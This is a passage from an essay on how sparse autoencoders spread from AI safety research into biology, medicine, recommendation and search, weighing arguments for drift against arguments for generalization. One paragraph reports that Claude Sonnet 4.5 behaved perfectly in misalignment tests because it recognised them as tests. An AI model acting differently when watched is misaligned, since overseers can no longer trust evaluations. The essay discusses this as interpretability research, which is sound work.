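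Settling the question would require monthly citation counts for each field, dated by first version and divided by the field's total output. Even then, a rise after March 2025 wouldn't show that researchers outside safety had weighed the negative results and disagreed with them, because many may not have seen them.

### Papers and use

A larger number of papers doesn't necessarily mean that SAEs are used more. Most of the applied studies in recommendation and medicine tested SAEs on recorded data, and a paper counts the same whether or not anyone uses its dictionary afterwards. The large share of studies about the method itself also inflates the total, because a paper on a new sparsity rule doesn't add a user. Many of the papers are preprints, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* marks both the EEG study and one of Kendiukhov's single-cell studies as not peer reviewed.

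There is better evidence that researchers reuse one another's dictionaries. In Lamsiyah and colleagues' classification, at least 64 of the 138 studies used or compared existing dictionaries, and their main contribution was not building a new one.

Commercial use is harder to see. Goodfire withdrew its product, but search software may be a more durable example. Some search systems describe each document by a weighted list of words. In *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Formal et al. (2026) replaced the words with features from an SAE built into the search model. They report that this consistently worked better than word lists across languages and on unfamiliar subjects, and they released models with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters.

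A search engine built this way would use SAE features on every query without anyone naming them. It would add one paper to a citation count however many people used it, as would a dictionary that nobody opened after publication. Download figures would come closer to measuring use, but they include automatic installations by testing software and can't show whether anyone relied on the features to make a decision.

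## Healthy generalization or drift from safety

The number of papers can't show whether the spread was a good thing. Safety researchers may have built a tool that also turned out to be useful elsewhere, or the tool may have drifted away from the problem they built it for. "Drift" could mean any of these:

- The aim changed. Researchers use SAEs to find binding sites or recommend films instead of looking for signs that a model might deceive people.
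- People and money moved. Researchers and funders who would have supported safety work put their effort into other fields.
- Standards of evidence fell. Researchers in the new fields accept results that safety researchers would have considered too weak.

The aim of the work clearly changed as sparse autoencoders spread to other fields, but that does not by itself harm safety. A loss of resources or a fall in standards would matter more, and both are harder to establish.

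### The argument that the method drifted

The argument that the spread harmed safety has four premises:

1. Safety researchers justified SAEs by a safety aim.
2. Researchers in other fields don't need that aim and don't test whether SAEs serve it.
3. They kept adopting SAEs after the method had done badly on safety tasks.
4. The spread cost safety research something.

Elhage and colleagues set out a safety aim before any of these SAEs existed, and similar concerns attracted many of the people who later worked on SAEs. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe two communities that study the insides of language models. Researchers in natural language processing began around 2016, often to find out how the models represent grammar. Another community, whose members call their work mechanistic interpretability, turned to language models around 2021. Many of them came from outside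 the field because they believed that these models could threaten human existence and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave millions of dollars in grants for this work. Bricken and colleagues' results then led to a burst of research on SAEs.

Safety was never the only justification. Korznikov and colleagues list safety applications among the benefits that researchers had claimed for SAEs, along with splitting activations into single concepts and working on very large models. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed insight into DNA and protein models among the benefits of interpretability, as well as explanations for decisions that legally require them. The first protein and genome dictionaries had already come out, so the essay shows that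 a prominent safety advocate welcomed the spread, but not that he had planned it.

Some adopters also give reasons for using SAEs that don't depend on whether an SAE could ever expose a deceptive model. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao and colleagues explain that SAEs need no labels and that work on language models suggested they would be good at finding concepts. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives almost the same reason, that a linear probe needs labelled concepts and an SAE doesn't.

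But safety researchers hadn't tested the aim much either. *EIS XIII*, a forum post about Anthropic's SAE work up to May 2024, criticizes the use of cherry-picked examples and calls on the company to show that its methods can compete on practical tasks. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, another forum post, says that most interpretability work wasn't meant to be useful. In late 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as "largely untested".

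Standards varied from one group to another, which weakens the claim that they fell as the method spread. Six months after Templeton and colleagues' paper, Simon and Zou compared their protein features with expert annotations and with a shuffled model, while several later studies of chest X-rays ran no such control. The safety researchers' standards were not consistently high either.

Adoption continued after the disappointing tests, but an SAE that does poorly at detecting harmful requests may still find binding sites, so those results gave protein researchers no reason to stop. Researchers in other fields should still have adopted the habit of comparing SAEs with a simple method that uses the same activations. The evaluations of SAeUron and of Biohub's enzyme classifier both lacked such a comparison. Safety researchers kept using SAEs too. *Mood Matters* (2026), a paper on how sentence structure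 can undermine a model's safety training, uses them to look for features and warns that not every feature will be interpretable.

### Whether safety research lost anything

Nobody seems to have measured whether the spread of sparse autoencoders to other fields took people or money away from safety research. To show that it did, someone would have to find that the researchers behind the early SAE papers had left safety for other fields, or trace the grants to see whether funding had moved.

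The available head counts can't replace such a study. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work full-time on interpretability. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff work on pragmatic interpretability. The two figures cover different groups, each at a single moment, so they can't be used to measure movement.

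The individual cases are mixed and too few to show a trend. DeepMind's team moved to other safety work, and says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it now chooses problems it considers critical to making artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, go well. Nothing suggests that the groups at Stanford, Tsinghua and Sber gave up safety research to study proteins or recommendations, so their work probably added to SAE research without reducing safety research. However, one researcher who studied vision SAEs at a safety training programme later joined Meta's video-generation team, and Goodfire's staff could have studied language models in the time they spent on Evo 2.

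Published concerns about resource use mostly focus on safety resources going into interpretability. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raise this concern in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They point out that a large model's weights take up terabytes, while people can only work with an explanation about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. Any readable explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, where the dangers often lie.

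Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and list SAEs among methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. They want fewer resources for mechanistic work and more attention to representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks has worked on that approach. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists the neglect of other safeguards as a risk, but does not estimate how large that risk is.

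Hendrycks and Hiscott don't discuss fields outside AI, but if they are right that SAEs have little safety value, safety research lost little when researchers took the method to protein models. The drift argument then holds only if those researchers would otherwise have done more useful safety work, and there is no evidence of how many would have.

### The argument that the method generalized

The opposing argument also rests on several premises:

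1. Discovery needs less than a complete and accurate map of a model's concepts.
2. Fields with outside evidence, such as annotated proteins, can check what the features mean.
3. Methods from those fields flow back into work on language models.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for discovery. They contrast this with known-concept use, in which the researcher supplies the concept, for instance to find texts that mention dogs or to make a chatbot flatter people less. In discovery, the researcher is looking for the concept, as when asking what makes people click on a headline. The answer can be an ordinary idea such as surprise, if the researcher did not already know that it predicts clicks.

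They point out that the two widely cited failures, in probing and steering, both involved known concepts, and explain why SAEs would do badly in such cases. An SAE's features can't contain more information about a text than the activation they came from, so a probe on the activation has an advantage. Steering with an SAE has to compete with simply asking the model, and developers have trained chatbots to follow instructions.

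Their main example of success is a method for finding hypotheses in text. Movva and colleagues, who built it, start with texts that have a known outcome, such as headlines and the number of clicks each received. A language model turns each text into a vector, and they train an SAE on the vectors. They pick the features that best predict the outcome and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. The method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, sorting texts by topic, counting phrases or skipping the SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

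A poor feature does less harm when SAEs are used to generate hypotheses, because researchers can test a hypothesis without the feature that suggested it. Suppose a "protest" feature misses half of all headlines about protests. Researchers can have people or a language model label the headlines directly, then see whether those about protests got more clicks. A filter that relied on the same feature would miss half the headlines it was supposed to catch. Discovery also doesn't need a complete dictionary, since one good hypothesis is useful even if the SAE missed ten others. Showing that a model has no dangerous concepts would require a dictionary that covers all of the model's concepts.

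Nanda (2025), at DeepMind, reached a similar view in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He calls SAEs "pretty great" for suggesting explanations that researchers didn't expect, but says they work less well than steering vectors and linear probes when researchers already know the concept. His example of a known concept comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in tests for misaligned behaviour because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers could run the tests properly after subtracting the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user, which did not require an SAE.

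### Objections to the discovery argument

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts. They also acknowledge that sparse autoencoders may succeed with known concepts, and cite SAeUron as a sign of this. Their distinction came after the results it explains, so fitting those results is weaker evidence for it than correctly predicting them would have been.

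Simpler methods can also compete with SAEs at discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in datasets by running a linear probe over ordinary text. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where teams had to work out what was wrong with a model. A member of DeepMind's team thought it unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that only look at a model's answers. Movva and colleagues' comparison of SAEs with other methods is therefore important evidence, but it covers text data and doesn't show that SAEs are the best way to find hypotheses about proteins.

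Marks agrees that SAEs don't have to be complete, arguing that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful. But the use he values most doesn't fit neatly into either of Peng and colleagues' categories, because the concept is known but no labelled data isolates it. The classifier that guessed professions by gender is one example. A safety example would be distinguishing a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer its user wants to hear. Both models may give the same answers in all the data anyone can collect.

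In his reply to Marks in March 2025, Nanda wrote that most of the impressive applications of SAEs were in discovery, and he leaned towards making discovery the field's main focus. Marks put much less weight on finding unexpected problems. Two people who agree about what SAEs can do may therefore disagree about whether SAEs' spread to other fields has taken a direction useful for safety.

### Outside evidence and what flows back

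In its essay on interpretability as a science, Goodfire argues that interpretability can lead to discoveries and that scientific models are good places to test the tools. Developers train these models mostly on measurements of the physical world, so researchers can compare a feature with something outside the model. Some of the models also outperform people at narrow tasks, which makes them a hard test. Goodfire gives the example of recovering a species' place on the evolutionary tree from Evo 2's activations. It still lists alignment as a goal, and describes a race to understand AI systems before they become too powerful. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in this optimism.

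The outside evidence is real, but in the protein and genome studies it mostly confirmed what biologists had already recorded.

The least documented part of the argument is that methods used in other fields flow back to language models. In the clearest case, Movva and colleagues first tested their method on social science questions, such as what language separates the parties in speeches to the US Congress. They later applied SAEs to the human judgements that companies use to train chatbots, and found that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that stressed environmental sustainability. This matters for safety because a chatbot trained on such judgements would learn the same preferences.

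Other researchers have used SAEs to compare versions of a language model. Tjuatja and Neubig found that a larger version of OLMo 2, an open model, was better than a smaller one at using old spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Nanda co-authored another such study. Peng and colleagues describe these studies as following the same pattern, in which researchers list concepts and select the ones that answer a question, but that doesn't show that the idea came from social science. Because all of this work is on text, it shows a return from one use of language models to another, not from biology or medicine.

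There is little to report for the other fields. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites *Archetypal SAE*, which Fel and colleagues developed for vision, but a citation doesn't show that anyone used the method. The evolutionary tree in Evo 2 may have influenced Goodfire's later interest in the geometry of language-model activations, though no published account describes this influence.

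Language-model research has borrowed from vision research before. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in work on image classifiers, to distinguish it from heat maps, then the usual method. His group moved to language models in 2021. Korznikov and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* echoes the title of a 2018 paper on image models, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. These ideas predate the spread of SAEs, so they show that methods can move from vision to language-model research, but not that fields adopting SAEs have contributed much in return.

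### How simple methods spread

A third, neutral possibility is that SAEs spread the way easy and visually appealing methods usually do. An adopter needs only activations and a small network to get a list of features to inspect.

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe earlier waves in language research that followed a similar course:

| Method | What attracted researchers | What critics found |
|---|---|---|
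| Word vectors | Arithmetic with vectors seemed to capture meaning | Many interesting properties didn't correlate with how models behaved |
| Attention maps | They seemed to show which words a model was looking at | They were often unreliable as explanations |
| Probes | They could extract grammar from activations | Without proper controls, random vectors sometimes appeared to contain more information than trained ones |

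Researchers kept the useful parts of these methods and added controls. Steering vectors, for example, still use the arithmetic of word vectors. SAEs have already gone through the same stages of excitement, comparison with simple methods, and tests on random networks.

Before DeepMind's announcement, Saphra and Wiegreffe also wrote that the alignment community might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability. They expected some funding and researchers to leave, and other researchers to continue out of curiosity and the belief that people should understand the tools they use. The SAE research that appeared after March 2025 fits this forecast.

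This explanation accounts better than either argument for why so many fields started within months of one another. It also explains why adoption didn't depend on the safety results. But it doesn't show whether the spread was good, because ease of use encourages people to try a method whether or not it suits the task.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends research without a plan, arguing that nobody could have foreseen how the most important breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's, would change the world. This is a good reason not to require every SAE paper to contribute to safety, but it isn't evidence that SAEs will improve safety, because most unplanned research doesn't lead to a breakthrough.

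### Three cases

The two arguments lead to different conclusions depending on what a feature is for and who can check it:

| | Evo 2 features | Removing concepts from image generators | Explaining clinical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the concept known in advance? | Usually | Yes | Usually not |
| How can someone check the feature? | Compare it with a genome database, or run an experiment | Look at the picture | Edit the feature for that patient, which a doctor can't easily do |
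| What happens if it is wrong? | Wasted experiments | A damaged picture, or one that still shows the concept | The doctor may trust a wrong diagnosis |

Evo 2 supports the generalization argument in principle, because researchers can check a match against genome databases and a false lead wastes an experiment. Peng and colleagues cite the work of Brixi and colleagues as a promising example of discovery, but that work mostly started from known concepts. Goodfire trained a probe to predict which variants cause disease, as Peng and colleagues' reasoning would suggest for a question with plenty of labels. The best candidates for discovery are still a few regions of viral DNA that a standard tool had missed.

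As for drift, Goodfire openly changed its aim in this work, and there is no evidence of what safety research lost. A laboratory result that began with an unnamed feature would considerably strengthen the case for healthy generalization.

Removing concepts from image generators is closer to the original aim, since stopping a model from producing explicit images is a safety task. DeepMind's team and Peng and colleagues both mentioned this use as an exception to the rule that SAEs struggle with known concepts, because it seemed to work. Cassano and colleagues have since found widespread damage in the edited pictures and got their best object results with an SAE trained on labels, so concept removal now looks less like an exception. In this case, the argument for drift is strongest on standards, because the benchmark counted grey smears as successes, but researchers in the same field exposed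 the problem.

Using SAEs to explain clinical predictions is harder to defend. A doctor who asks why a model diagnosed heart failure doesn't know which concepts the answer will contain, so this would count as discovery under Peng and colleagues' definition, and they list explaining a model's predictions among the uses of SAEs. But discovery can tolerate errors because its findings are checked later, and clinical explanations lack that check.

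Clinical explanations also need some of the completeness that enumerative safety needed. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases applies directly, because a short explanation is most likely to leave out something important when a patient has a rare combination of illnesses.

Adopters in medicine are not solely to blame for this. Goodfire also presents tracing medical and financial decisions as a use of interpretability, and Amodei included legally required explanations among its benefits. A hospital could get more out of SAEs by asking a question it can check. For example, Peng and colleagues suggest asking which symptoms in medical records predict how patients will fare. The hospital could use an SAE to propose symptoms and then test them on other patients' records.
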